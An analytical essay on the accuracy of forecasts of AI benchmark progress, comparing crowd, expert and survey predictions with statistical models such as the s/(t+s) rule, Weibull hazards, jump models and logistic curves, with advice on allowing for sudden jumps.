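In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, a larger set of 111 questions that covered more than benchmarks. The questions were due to resolve between six months and more than six years later. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. He found the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which each result fell, with higher percentiles always meaning faster progress. The 69 percentiles were spread evenly, as they should be for an unbiased crowd.

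The errors cancelled out only because the crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but by no more than chance could explain. Prieto questions how much the subjects other than benchmarks have to do with AI progress, since one computing question concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference dates. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after.

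He also looked at 34 Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020 and found no bias. He cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected too much progress. At that point, there was little support for the claim that forecasters always underestimate AI.

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey also erred in both directions on questions that weren't about benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but about 0.6% did.

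### Forecasts that expected too much

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the most famous overprediction. In 1957 he forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. David Levy, who doubted such forecasts, won his 1968 bet.

Simon was more optimistic than many of his colleagues. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 scientists on when computers would reach human level, and the median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was longer than the estimates in almost all later surveys, though the form seems to have offered only five choices, so some people may have rounded up from 35. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so even this cautious median was too early. The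 early field's reputation for wild optimism comes largely from public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 257 public predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, so people kept predicting a similar wait even after earlier forecasters had been wrong. All 15 had expected human-level AI too early, but this was inevitable because human-level AI hadn't arrived.

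The paper's best-known conclusion, that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. A column for how each person had reached the prediction, which included "expert authority" as an option, had apparently been misread as showing who was an expert. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

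Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the people who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people who had chosen to work on general AI expected it soonest, much as the specialists in the 2022 tournament expected faster progress in their own fields. The table can't show which group was most accurate.

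Some milestones for narrower tasks have also arrived late. Alexander counted six milestones from Grace's 2016 survey that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later. All six early ones had a median date of 2026, and the late ones had medians of 2022 or earlier. The surveyed researchers were too optimistic about tasks that seemed close and too pessimistic about tasks that seemed a decade away. They gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best Angry Birds players by 2023, and it hadn't. According to Planned Obsolescence, games and robotics generally moved more slowly than the researchers expected, and language and programming moved faster.

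### Method against scaling

New methods might be harder to foresee than larger models. In 2021, the same crowd forecast scores on both MATH and MMLU. Most of the first year's gain on MATH came from new techniques, while most of the gain on MMLU came from more efficient scaling. The crowd's error on MATH was more than three times its error on MMLU.

The difference is less certain when measured against the gain the crowd expected. MATH rose by 43 points when the crowd expected about 6, or 7.5 times as much. MMLU's gain was a little over four times the forecast gain if it started from the 53.9% on Steinhardt's leaderboard, but less than twice the forecast gain if it started from GPT-3's 44%.

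In the second year the order reversed. Hypermind's crowd was 5.5 points too low on MATH and 13.9 points too low on MMLU, where GPT-4's gain came mainly from scaling. The evidence covers only two benchmarks over two years, and the two years gave opposite results. A fair comparison is also difficult because a forecaster who follows the trend will, by definition, badly miss any method-driven jump. A proper test would collect every new record, sort the records by cause, and only then look at the forecasts.

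Scaling can surprise people even when they know the theory. Alexander reports that in April 2022, the Metaculus forecast date for a first, fairly weak form of general AI suddenly moved much closer. Most commenters attributed the change to PaLM, Google's scaled-up language model. One said such results were predictable from earlier papers but still removed uncertainty. If the results had been that predictable, the forecast should have moved before they came out.

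### Rival explanations

Forecasters who anchor too closely on the current score will underestimate anything that grows. Prieto's results count against this as a general explanation, because the crowd overestimated computing power and research output, which also tend to grow. Forecasts for FrontierMath also fit it poorly. Before o3, respondents to the AI 2025 survey expected the record to gain about 9 points by the end of 2025. After o3 raised the record to 24%, they expected a gain of about 27 points. They seem to have extrapolated from the latest jump instead of staying close to the current score.

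There is better evidence that forecasters anchored on an outdated score, because the survey quoted an old Cybench record that could account for half the error on the Cybench question.

Overconfidence, meaning distributions that are too narrow, makes errors look extreme but doesn't by itself push them in one direction. Prieto found overconfidence among the forecasts that were too optimistic. When the result fell below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be under the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, but with good calibration it would be four times as likely to be in the higher range. By contrast, the benchmark intervals in the AI 2025 survey were about as wide as they should have been. Overconfidence helps explain why the MATH result was so far out in the tail, but not why so many benchmark forecasts were low.

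A company can know about its own unpublished record months before most forecasters do, as happened with GPT-4's MMLU score. The Hypermind participant had declined to use such knowledge, and in the comments on *AI forecasting two years in*, one reader told the participant that a prediction market should welcome inside information. Another reader replied that people who have promised a company secrecy are bound by that promise. As long as most insiders agree with the second reader, public forecasts will lag behind what laboratories know.

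This lag probably explains errors of months rather than years. Noam Brown said the Olympiad result surprised OpenAI's own researchers, so inside knowledge didn't always help for long. Prieto's crowd was also no more accurate on questions due within a year than on those due in about two years.

Both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive AI training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Cotra, writing there in 2023, thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. Participants who forecast low spending argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting costs. Forecasters who expect small budgets will also expect small gains from scaling, which fits the errors on MMLU.

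It fits MATH in 2022 much less well, because model size contributed little to Minerva's jump. Prieto's finding that forecasters overestimated computing power isn't really a contradiction, because his questions were about things like the best chips' performance per dollar, and companies can spend far more on training without chips becoming cheaper.

**Resolution rules** can produce errors in either direction, as the ARC grand prize and Minerva's arrival on the closing day showed. But Prieto reviewed the tournament's biggest misses and found that none felt like a case of a record-breaking paper appearing just before the deadline. Rules also can't explain why the crowds missed on MMLU in both years, since nobody disputed those scores.

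The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Forecasters underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find on new language benchmarks and how much money companies would spend, and some also made their probability distributions too narrow. Anchoring and secrecy made some forecasts worse.

A reader of *AI forecasting one year in* asked whether people could make money by betting on faster progress, if everyone was so bad at forecasting it. That would have worked on MATH and MMLU, and later on FrontierMath Tier 4. It would have lost money on SWE-bench Verified and the ARC grand prize, and on the easier FrontierMath tiers for anyone who bet above the Metaculus median in early 2025. The bias reversed from one year to the next, so it would have been hard to exploit.

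### Experts and generalists

Specialists have usually forecast AI benchmark results more accurately than generalists. They did so on all four of the AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute reported from the 2022 tournament, and again on FrontierMath in the 2025 panel. After the June 2023 results, Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly equal first, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters, and Hypermind's forecasters. The 2024 results weren't yet known, so he used the Metaculus crowd's newer forecasts in their place.

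Expertise may not explain why some groups forecast better than others. Steinhardt suggested that experts who choose to register forecasts are more likely to be right than the average researcher. The surveyed researchers, who were not self-selected in this way, did very badly in 2022. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so its good results probably owe more to users who follow AI news and revise their forecasts than to formal expertise. The older Metaculus set, in which AI safety specialists and top forecasters answered together, had an average log score of 1.77 on numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament. This is only weak evidence that mixing the two groups helps, because the questions differed.

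Discussion between the groups could also make forecasts worse. The tournament's experts initially forecast a much higher cost for the largest training run than the superforecasters did. After the debate, the experts lowered their forecasts, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

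## Models of when a long-standing benchmark will fall

Nearly all the forecasts discussed so far came from people's judgment. A forecaster can also start from a formula that needs little more than the benchmark's age. In these models, a benchmark "falls" when a system first reaches a fixed threshold, such as 85% on ARC or a win against a Go professional. In 2014, the simplest such formula gave a program an 11% chance of beating a Go professional within two years, and it would have given the same answer for any other challenge that had stood for 17 years.

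### A constant chance of falling

The most basic model assumes that a benchmark is equally likely to fall at any moment. Its hazard rate λ is the chance per year that it falls, given that it hasn't fallen yet. The chance that it falls within the next s years is

1 − exp(−λs).

With λ = 0.1 per year, the chance that a benchmark falls is 9.5% within one year, 39% within five and 63% within ten. In this model, a benchmark that has stood for twenty years is as likely to fall in the next year as a new one.

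In practice nobody knows λ, and twenty years of failed attempts are evidence that it is low.

### An unknown rate and the s/(t + s) rule

To allow for this, the forecaster gives λ a probability distribution. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities with two settings, a and b. Averaging over every possible λ gives the chance that a new benchmark is still standing after s years:

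(b / (b + s))^a.

This waiting time has a Lomax distribution, which is fat-tailed. With a = 1 and b = 10, the average λ is 0.1 as before, but the chance that a benchmark stands for a century is 10/110, or 9%, compared with 0.005% if λ is known to be 0.1. The chance is higher when λ is uncertain because λ might be close to zero.

Each year without a fall makes high values of λ less plausible, and the mathematics amounts to adding the elapsed time to b. For a benchmark that has stood t years, the chance of a fall within s more years is

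1 − ((b + t) / (b + t + s))^a.

With a = 1 and b = 0 this becomes

s / (t + s).

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive the same formula from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. For a region that has had no earthquake for a decade, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next decade if each decade counts as one trial, and 48% if each year does. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches 50%, which is s/(t + s) with t and s both equal to 10 years.

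The rule also implies that a benchmark has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Statisticians call this the Lindy effect. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it arises even when each object's hazard is constant, because an object's survival is evidence that its hazard is low. A long-standing benchmark therefore needn't have become any harder.

Here is the rule applied to three benchmarks that fell soon afterwards.

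| Benchmark | Date of forecast | Start of the clock | Years standing | Chance of a fall | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2014 | Deep Blue's chess win, 1997 | 17 | 2/19 = 11% in two years | 2031 |
| Protein structure | 2018 | First CASP contest, 1994 | 24 | 2/26 = 8% in two years | 2042 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | Publication, 2019 | 5 | 1/6 = 17% in one year | 2029 |

Their log scores are −3.2, −3.7 and −2.6 bits. These are poor scores, but the rule did treat each fall as a real possibility.

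### Where to start the clock, and what to count

The Go figure depends heavily on the starting date, and three dates are defensible. Using 1997 assumes that serious effort moved to Go once chess had fallen. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968, which makes the benchmark 46 years old in 2014 and cuts the chance to 4%. Starting in 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search was introduced, raises it to 20%.

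The rule also works poorly for young benchmarks. In September 2021 the MATH test was six months old, so the rule gave a 60% chance that it would fall by the following June. That probability would have been the same whether "fall" meant a score of 30% or 99%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula gives too high a probability when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

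Setting b above zero helps. With a = 1, b is the number of years that a brand-new benchmark has an even chance of surviving, and the rule becomes s/(b + t + s). If b is three years, the figure for MATH drops from 60% to 18%, while the 2014 figure for Go drops only from 11% to 9%. Choosing b means judging how hard the test looked when it came out, and that judgment matters less as the benchmark ages.

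*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, applied the same correction when estimating the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036. Laplace's rule gave 20%, based on 64 years of failure since 1956. Davidson thought this was far too high because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. When he lowered that chance to 1 in 300, which is close to setting b at 300, the estimate fell to 4%.

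He then defined trials by research inputs instead of years. The estimate rose from 4% to 8% when a trial was a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% when he used the computation behind the largest systems. Those inputs were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many more trials than the same number of past years. The same reasoning applies to a famous benchmark.

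### A hazard that rises

Under the s/(t + s) rule, a benchmark that has stood for t years has a hazard rate of 1/t, which declines every year. But people may work harder on the benchmark each year, which could raise the hazard. The ARC Prize offered $500,000 in prize money for a five-year-old test, and DeepMind assigned a large team to Go and then to protein structure prediction.

The Weibull model lets the hazard change with age. With a scale c, in years, and a shape k, the hazard at age t and the chance of lasting to that age are

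h(t) = (k/c) × (t/c)^(k−1),

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k).

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls with age if k is below 1, and rises with age if k is above 1. If k is 2, the hazard is proportional to age, so a benchmark that has stood for twenty years is twice as likely to fall in the next month as it was at ten years.

The next table gives the chance that a benchmark will fall within two years. The constant-hazard and Weibull columns both assume that a new benchmark has a 50% chance of lasting 20 years.

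| Years standing | s/(t + s) rule | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 7% | 1% |
| 5 | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| 10 | 17% | 7% | 7% |
| 17 | 11% | 7% | 12% |
| 30 | 6% | 7% | 19% |

When a benchmark is 17 years old, as Go was in 2014, the rule and the Weibull model give it nearly the same chance of falling, although one chance decreases with age and the other increases. A forecaster who looked only at that year couldn't tell which model was right.

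The Weibull column assumes that the forecaster knows c, which is as unrealistic as knowing λ. If c is as uncertain as λ was in the s/(t + s) rule, the chance of a fall becomes

1 − (t / (t + s))^k.

With k = 2 this gives 20% for Go, 15% for protein structure and 31% for ARC, a little under twice the earlier figures. The forecaster's hazard is now k/t, which still falls as the benchmark ages. Ord proves more generally that if the hazard grows as any fixed power of time and its scale is uncertain enough, long survival still makes the forecaster expect a longer wait, because the evidence that the benchmark is hard outweighs the effect of growing effort.

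Exponential growth in the hazard breaks the pattern. Suppose the chance of a fall depends on total effort, and annual effort is multiplied by g every year. Putting effort in place of years in the s/(t + s) rule gives the chance of a fall in the next year as

(g^(t+1) − g^t) / (g^(t+1) − 1),

which approaches 1 − 1/g for an old benchmark. If effort grows by 40% a year, a long-standing benchmark has a 29% chance of falling every year, however old it is. For ARC after five years, the formula gives 33% with 40% growth and 51% if effort doubled every year, compared with 17% if effort was flat.

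The forecaster therefore needs evidence about effort. More entrants, a new prize, or a large company hiring people to work on the problem would each justify a rising hazard rate. So would fast general progress that helps on the test, as better language models did on MMLU. A benchmark's fame alone is weak evidence, because researchers can lose interest in a test that nobody seems able to improve on.

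The value of k is hard to determine from past benchmarks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines a similar problem in data on how long AI agents work before they fail. Several analysts had fitted Weibull curves to such data and found k below 1, apparently because agents became less likely to fail as a task went on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant, because agents fail early on the hard ones. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two explanations, but this test isn't possible for benchmarks because each one falls only once.

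### Modelling the score

All these models treat a fall as a yes-or-no event. They ignore the current score, although a benchmark at 80% of its threshold is surely closer to falling than one at 5%. The alternative is to model the score itself as a steady trend with occasional jumps:

score after s years = current score + m × s + ordinary variation + J₁ + … + J_N.

Here m is the usual gain per year, N is the number of jumps, and each J is the size of one jump. Jumps arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, so the chance of no jump in s years is exp(−rs).

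In an example with illustrative numbers, a benchmark's best score is 7%. Ordinary progress adds an average of 5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Jumps come once every five years on average (r = 0.2 per year), and their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 points.

| Gain over one year | Trend only | Trend with jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 points | 6 points |
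| 95th percentile | 13 points | 34 points |
| Chance of more than 30 points | 1 in 3.5 million | 6% |
| Chance of more than 43 points | Less than 1 in a trillion | 3% |

The jumps hardly change the median, because in most years none occurs. They make the upper tail far heavier, because a gain of 30 points is almost impossible under a normal distribution but one moderately large jump can produce it. Minerva gained roughly 43 points on MATH.

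The model doesn't need to include jumps when progress is regular, and chess is the best example. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose almost linearly from 1984 to 2018. The only notable jump was small and seems to have come partly from faster computers that the association introduced at about the same time.

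### Ceilings and S-curves

Adding points has an obvious flaw, since the illustrative model gives about a 0.3% chance of a score above 100%. Most forecasters therefore prefer a logistic curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply in the middle and flattens near the top. The easiest way to use it is to convert a score p, written as a fraction, into

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

and to put the trend and the jumps on z. When z increases at a steady rate, p follows the S-shaped curve and never passes 1.

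Minerva raised z for the MATH record by 2.6, taking the score from 6.9% to 50.3%. Another increase of 2.6 would take it only to 93%. Over the next year the record rose 19 points, which raised z by 0.8. It then rose another 25 points, to 94.8% at the start of 2025, which raised z by 2.1. A forecaster watching the percentages would have thought these last two gains were similar, but the second was two and a half times as large in z. It also took half a year longer.

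The early part of a logistic curve is almost exponential, which helps in forecasting tests where scores start near zero. On ARC-AGI-3, extending the rise from 0.43% to 7.8% for two more months at the same rate in log-odds gives 38%. This is well below GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, but about three times what a straight line through the percentages gave. A plain exponential curve comes closer, at about 54%, but it can go above 100%.

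The curve needs a ceiling, which is often unknown because wrong official answers can put it below 100%. This may have happened on FrontierMath Tier 4. Ott and colleagues note that the floor isn't always zero either, since guessing between two equally common answers scores 50%. Early scores are almost no help in estimating the ceiling, so a forecaster who assumes 100% when the true ceiling is 85% will do well for years and then predict scores that are much too high.

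Progress can also slow before scores reach the ceiling because test questions vary in difficulty. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), models solve the easy questions first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. An improvement that would have added 40 points in the middle of the range may add only a few near the top.

### How often technologies leave their trends

The jump model needs a jump rate, and there are few good estimates. The largest collection is from AI Impacts, where *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends, including the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the power of explosives and the length of bridges. Ten events clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead of its previous course, and five more clearly put one 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 departed from the trend by ten years or more, but the earlier data were too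 unclear to support firm conclusions about them. According to AI Impacts' main page, 20 of 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more.

That is over half, but AI Impacts looked for trends that somebody already suspected had jumped. The essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this. Its author found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that closer study would confirm about a third of them as large and robust. That would be 4 of 50, or 8%, which the author thought might still be too high.

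Some of the jumps were predictable. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best liners. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could set a transatlantic record until one had the range to cross. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could plausibly have foreseen the jump in speed that came with the first intercontinental missiles. Something similar happens when a benchmark gives credit only for a complete solution. A model can improve for a long time at the individual steps of a proof and score nothing until it can combine them into a complete proof.

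The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of warships had followed a steeper curve, and if ships in general followed it too, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

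The best available figure for how often AI benchmark scores jump is the 22% of score curves that Ott and colleagues classified as flat and then suddenly rising. If the typical curve covered four years, which is only a guess, 22% per curve would imply a jump rate of about 6% a year. With r = 0.06 in the illustrative model, the chance of a gain above 30 points falls from 6% to about 2%, which is still tens of thousands of times the chance without jumps. The data are also limited, since only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks in the study had results from three or more dates.

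### How long benchmarks last

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found 29 highly saturated. A benchmark is highly saturated when the gap between the first and fifth scores is too small, relative to the margin of error, to separate the top five models. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

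A constant hazard can't easily explain such a small difference. Even if every benchmark in the young group had been two years old, a constant hazard that produced 42.9% saturation by then would have produced about 75% after five years. The shortfall suggests that benchmarks differ a lot, with easy ones saturating quickly and hard ones lasting longer, as the gamma model assumes.

Akhtar and colleagues' results call for caution. Most of their sample came from benchmarks that at least five developer reports had used, so old tests that fell quickly and dropped out of use are probably missing. They also measure how tightly the top models' scores are bunched, which is different from whether a benchmark has fallen. Five models can be bunched at a low score, which the researchers call stagnation, and a new method may then pull them apart. They list ARC-AGI as unsaturated, although o3 had already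 passed the 85% line on the first set. The categories also depend on how many models are compared. When the researchers used the top three instead of the top five, fewer than half of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses a simpler measure, counting a reasoning benchmark as beaten once any AI model scores 80%. By November 2025, AI models had beaten nearly all the benchmarks released before that year, and nearly all the unbeaten ones were recent. Tests of very different ages had therefore fallen within the same few years. None of the age-based models predicts this, because they treat each benchmark separately. It makes more sense if most tests depend on the same general AI models, so that one improvement leads to many being beaten at once. For language benchmarks, the calendar year may predict when a test will fall better than the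 test's age does.

### The models beside the forecasts people made

Go experts were hardly more pessimistic than the s/(t + s) rule. With a 1997 start, the rule in 2014 gave a 50% chance of a win by 2031, close to the 2035 that David Levy had been quoting. Rémi Coulom's "maybe ten years" was more optimistic than the rule. If he meant ten years as a median and assumed a constant hazard, his estimate implied about a 13% chance of a win in the next two years, compared with the rule's 11%. In 2012, the rule gave a 40% chance of a win within ten years, so someone following it would also have stayed seated when the moderator at the Turing centenary event asked who expected a win sooner than that.

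Venki Ramakrishnan attributed a forecast of "decades" to protein researchers. That also matches the rule, which in 2018 gave even odds that the benchmark would stand for another 24 years. Mohammed AlQuraishi's forecast of four years was much bolder, since the rule gave only a 14% chance of a fall that soon. He had looked at the scores, which had begun to climb, and his forecast depended on that trend continuing.

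Crowds did better than the rule when they had new information. In December 2015, the rule gave a 5% chance that a program would beat a Go professional in 2016. Metaculus gave 30%, which scores 2.5 bits better. In December 2024, Manifold gave the ARC grand prize a 49% chance, nearly three times the rule's 17%, even though the prize had stricter conditions than a high score by any system. In June, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, and his estimate was probably close to the rule's 18%.

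The forecasts of the Olympiad gold medal compare less well with the rule. Working backward from the rule gives how long a challenge must have stood to justify a given probability. Christiano's 8% for a period of almost three and a half years corresponds to a challenge that has stood for 39 years, and Yudkowsky's 16% to one that has stood for 18. The superforecasters' 2.3% corresponds to well over a century, longer than electronic computers have existed. A forecaster would have needed strong evidence about mathematics or AI to justify 2.3%, because the fact that no machine had yet won gold wasn't enough.

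On MATH, the Hypermind crowd gave almost no probability to the 50.3% that Minerva reached. Even the cautious version of the rule, with b set at three years, implied an 18% chance of a fall by the deadline. But the rule gives the same probability for a threshold of 50% as for one of 95%, so a forecaster who relied on it for MATH could have badly overestimated the chance of a fall.

This comparison includes only benchmarks that fell, so it makes low probabilities look worse than they were. A fair test would apply each model to every benchmark that had not fallen by some past date, then count how many fell afterward.

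## How a forecaster should allow for jumps

A forecaster who expects occasional jumps in benchmark scores has to decide how much probability to move from ordinary outcomes into the upper tail. Under the log scoring rule, simple arithmetic shows when this improves the expected score.

### The price of a wider tail

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance that a record will jump past some high threshold within a year, and is thinking of saying 10% instead. If the jump comes, the higher forecast scores better by

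log₂(0.10 / 0.01) = 3.32 bits.

If it doesn't come, the forecaster gave 90% to what happened instead of 99%, and loses

log₂(0.99 / 0.90) = 0.14 bits.

Let f be the fraction of such questions that end in a jump. The higher forecast does better on average when

3.32 × f > 0.14 × (1 − f),

which works out at f > 0.14 / 3.46, or about 4%. One jump in 25 questions pays for the caution on the other 24.

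| Change in the stated chance | Gain if the jump comes | Cost if it doesn't | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 2.32 bits | 0.06 bits | 2.5% |
| 1% to 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.14 bits | 4% |
| 1% to 30% | 4.91 bits | 0.50 bits | 9% |
| 10% to 20% | 1.00 bit | 0.17 bits | 15% |

The calculation is a reason not to forecast 1%, but it doesn't justify forecasting 10%. If jumps occur 4% of the time, the two forecasts tie and a forecast of 4% beats both. Under the Brier score, they tie if jumps occur 5.5% of the time, halfway between the two forecasts.

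The Hypermind contest's first year, the AI 2025 survey and the expert panel's first round together had nine questions with percentage scores, all written before anyone knew the results. Two results (MATH in 2022 and Cybench in 2025) were at least 20 points above the median forecast, and one of those was more than 30 points above it. That is 22% of the questions at the 20-point threshold and 11% at the 30-point threshold, both well over 4%. But nine questions are very few. If the true frequency were 4% and the questions were independent, there would be a 31% chance of at least one such result and about a 5% chance of at least two.

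Widening the tail of a forecast doesn't help if it is already wide enough. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave 80% intervals that contained the result 81% of the time, so most of them had no reason to change their intervals.

### Start from the trend, then widen it

The best reason to begin with trend extrapolation is that neither individual forecasters nor their combined median clearly beat it in the 2022 tournament. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the write-up of Katja Grace's 2016 survey, notes that single breakthroughs are unpredictable but long-run progress in areas such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, so extrapolation might work even in a field that depends on discoveries. It also cites a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

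A recent example is ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark comparing AI forecasters with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 Brier points and found that AI systems had gained 0.015 in a year. Extending that trend gave parity in November 2026. The institute's panel gave its forecasts at about the same time. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had "likely" reached parity, four months before the trend's date and years before the panel's dates. Critics dispute the announcement, and the panel was asked about beating superforecasters, which is harder than matching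 them.

The line works better on a log-odds scale than on raw percentages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this scale to connect different tests:

score = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here σ is the logistic curve, C the general capability of a model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α how steeply its scores respond to capability. If two tests have the same α, the same gain in capability that lifts a score from 10% to 50% on one lifts a score from 50% to 90% on the other. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate C, which is estimated from many tests, and use it to predict the score on a test with almost no history of its own, such as MATH in 2021.

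The simplest way to allow for a jump is to mix the trend forecast with a much wider one:

mixture = (1 − w) × trend forecast + w × wide forecast.

The mixture always gives the result at least 1 − w times the trend forecast's probability, so it can never score more than log₂(1 / (1 − w)) bits worse than the trend forecast, which is 0.15 bits when w is 10%. If someone in 2021 had put 90% weight on the Hypermind crowd's MATH forecast and spread the other 10% evenly from 0 to 100%, they would have given a 5% chance to a score above 50%, for a log score of −4.3 bits. Samotsvety's specialists gave such a score only about a 25% chance even by 2026.

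The right size for w is uncertain. *Power laws in speedrunning and machine learning* tried to model the size of each new record. Its model beat a forecast of no improvement, but the researchers had too little machine learning data to confirm the pattern.

### List the sources of gain, and leave room for others

In July 2022 Steinhardt's group listed what might raise the MATH record above 50.3%. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives a number for each item.

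| Possible source of gain | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| A better way than majority voting to choose among attempts | Easily 8 points, at most 25 |
| Longer training on mathematical text | About 5 points |
| A better balance between model size and training text | About 4 points |
| Better step-by-step prompts | 3 to 5 points, possibly 10 |
| A larger model | A couple of points |

The likely gains from the items add up to 22 to 24 points. Steinhardt expected only some of the items to happen and gave a median forecast of 21, assuming a large organisation tried. The actual gain was 19.3.

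He gave a 12% chance of no significant progress, twice what independent causes would imply. An 18% chance of no major language model paper and a 33% chance of no major mathematics paper multiply to 6%, but a slow year for one is probably slow for the other, and a new model's developers might not test it on MATH.

He later credited about 10 of the points gained to sources he had left off the list or pictured differently. In *ai forecasting two years in* he concluded that forecasters should always consider an "other" item. Companies may use unpublished tricks, and some well-known improvements go unused because nobody has got around to them. This is one forecast, and the breakdown is guesswork, but it suggests that forecasters should give "other" more than a point or two.

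### Ask what a large team could do now

Coulom's ten years for Go was a forecast for small teams. A forecaster can separate the two cases:

P(fall) = P(large team tries) × P(success if it tries) + P(no large team tries) × P(success anyway).

For Go in 2014, a forecaster might have guessed a 20% chance of a large effort within two years, a 60% chance that such an effort would succeed, and a 5% chance of success without one. Together these give a 16% chance of success (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). The numbers are only illustrative, but the first two are easier to argue about than a single number for the whole event.

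Brundage adds that delay makes jumps bigger because hardware improves in the meantime. The same algorithms would probably have failed ten or twenty years earlier for lack of hardware. If DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later, the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one jump. So a problem that a rich company has ignored while computers improved is a good candidate for a jump.

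Published results sometimes show how much an existing system can do beyond its benchmark score. The smaller Minerva's results over 256 attempts per problem led Steinhardt to infer that the larger model could find a correct solution to about 80% of the MATH problems, 30 points above its recorded score.

Finally, the forecaster should multiply the chance of the event by the chance that the judge will recognise it. The forecaster should also check the question's basic facts. Some AI 2025 respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above the test's theoretical maximum of about 1.82, which Epoch AI calculated from figures in the survey's notes. Others started from a SWE-bench Verified record of 55%, although OpenAI had already reported 71.7%.

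### Signs that came before a jump, and before a disappointment

Most of the jumps had visible forerunners. The table sets them beside similar signs that came before a target survived.

| Sign | What followed | Did the target fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Go program Zen climbs from 5 to 6 dan in under a year, 2011–12 | Zen first touches 7 dan in January 2016 | No, not within the two years most voters expected |
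| A neural network plays good Go without search, December 2014; Facebook's program gains 2 to 3 dan in months | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol | Yes |
| First AlphaFold makes almost two contests' progress in one, 2018 | AlphaFold 2 reaches a median of 92.4 in 2020 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 wins by 25 points, 2020 | No Alphabet company wins the next contest | No, against a 90% forecast |
| DeepMind's systems score 28 points at the 2024 Olympiad | Two models reach the gold standard in 2025 | Yes |
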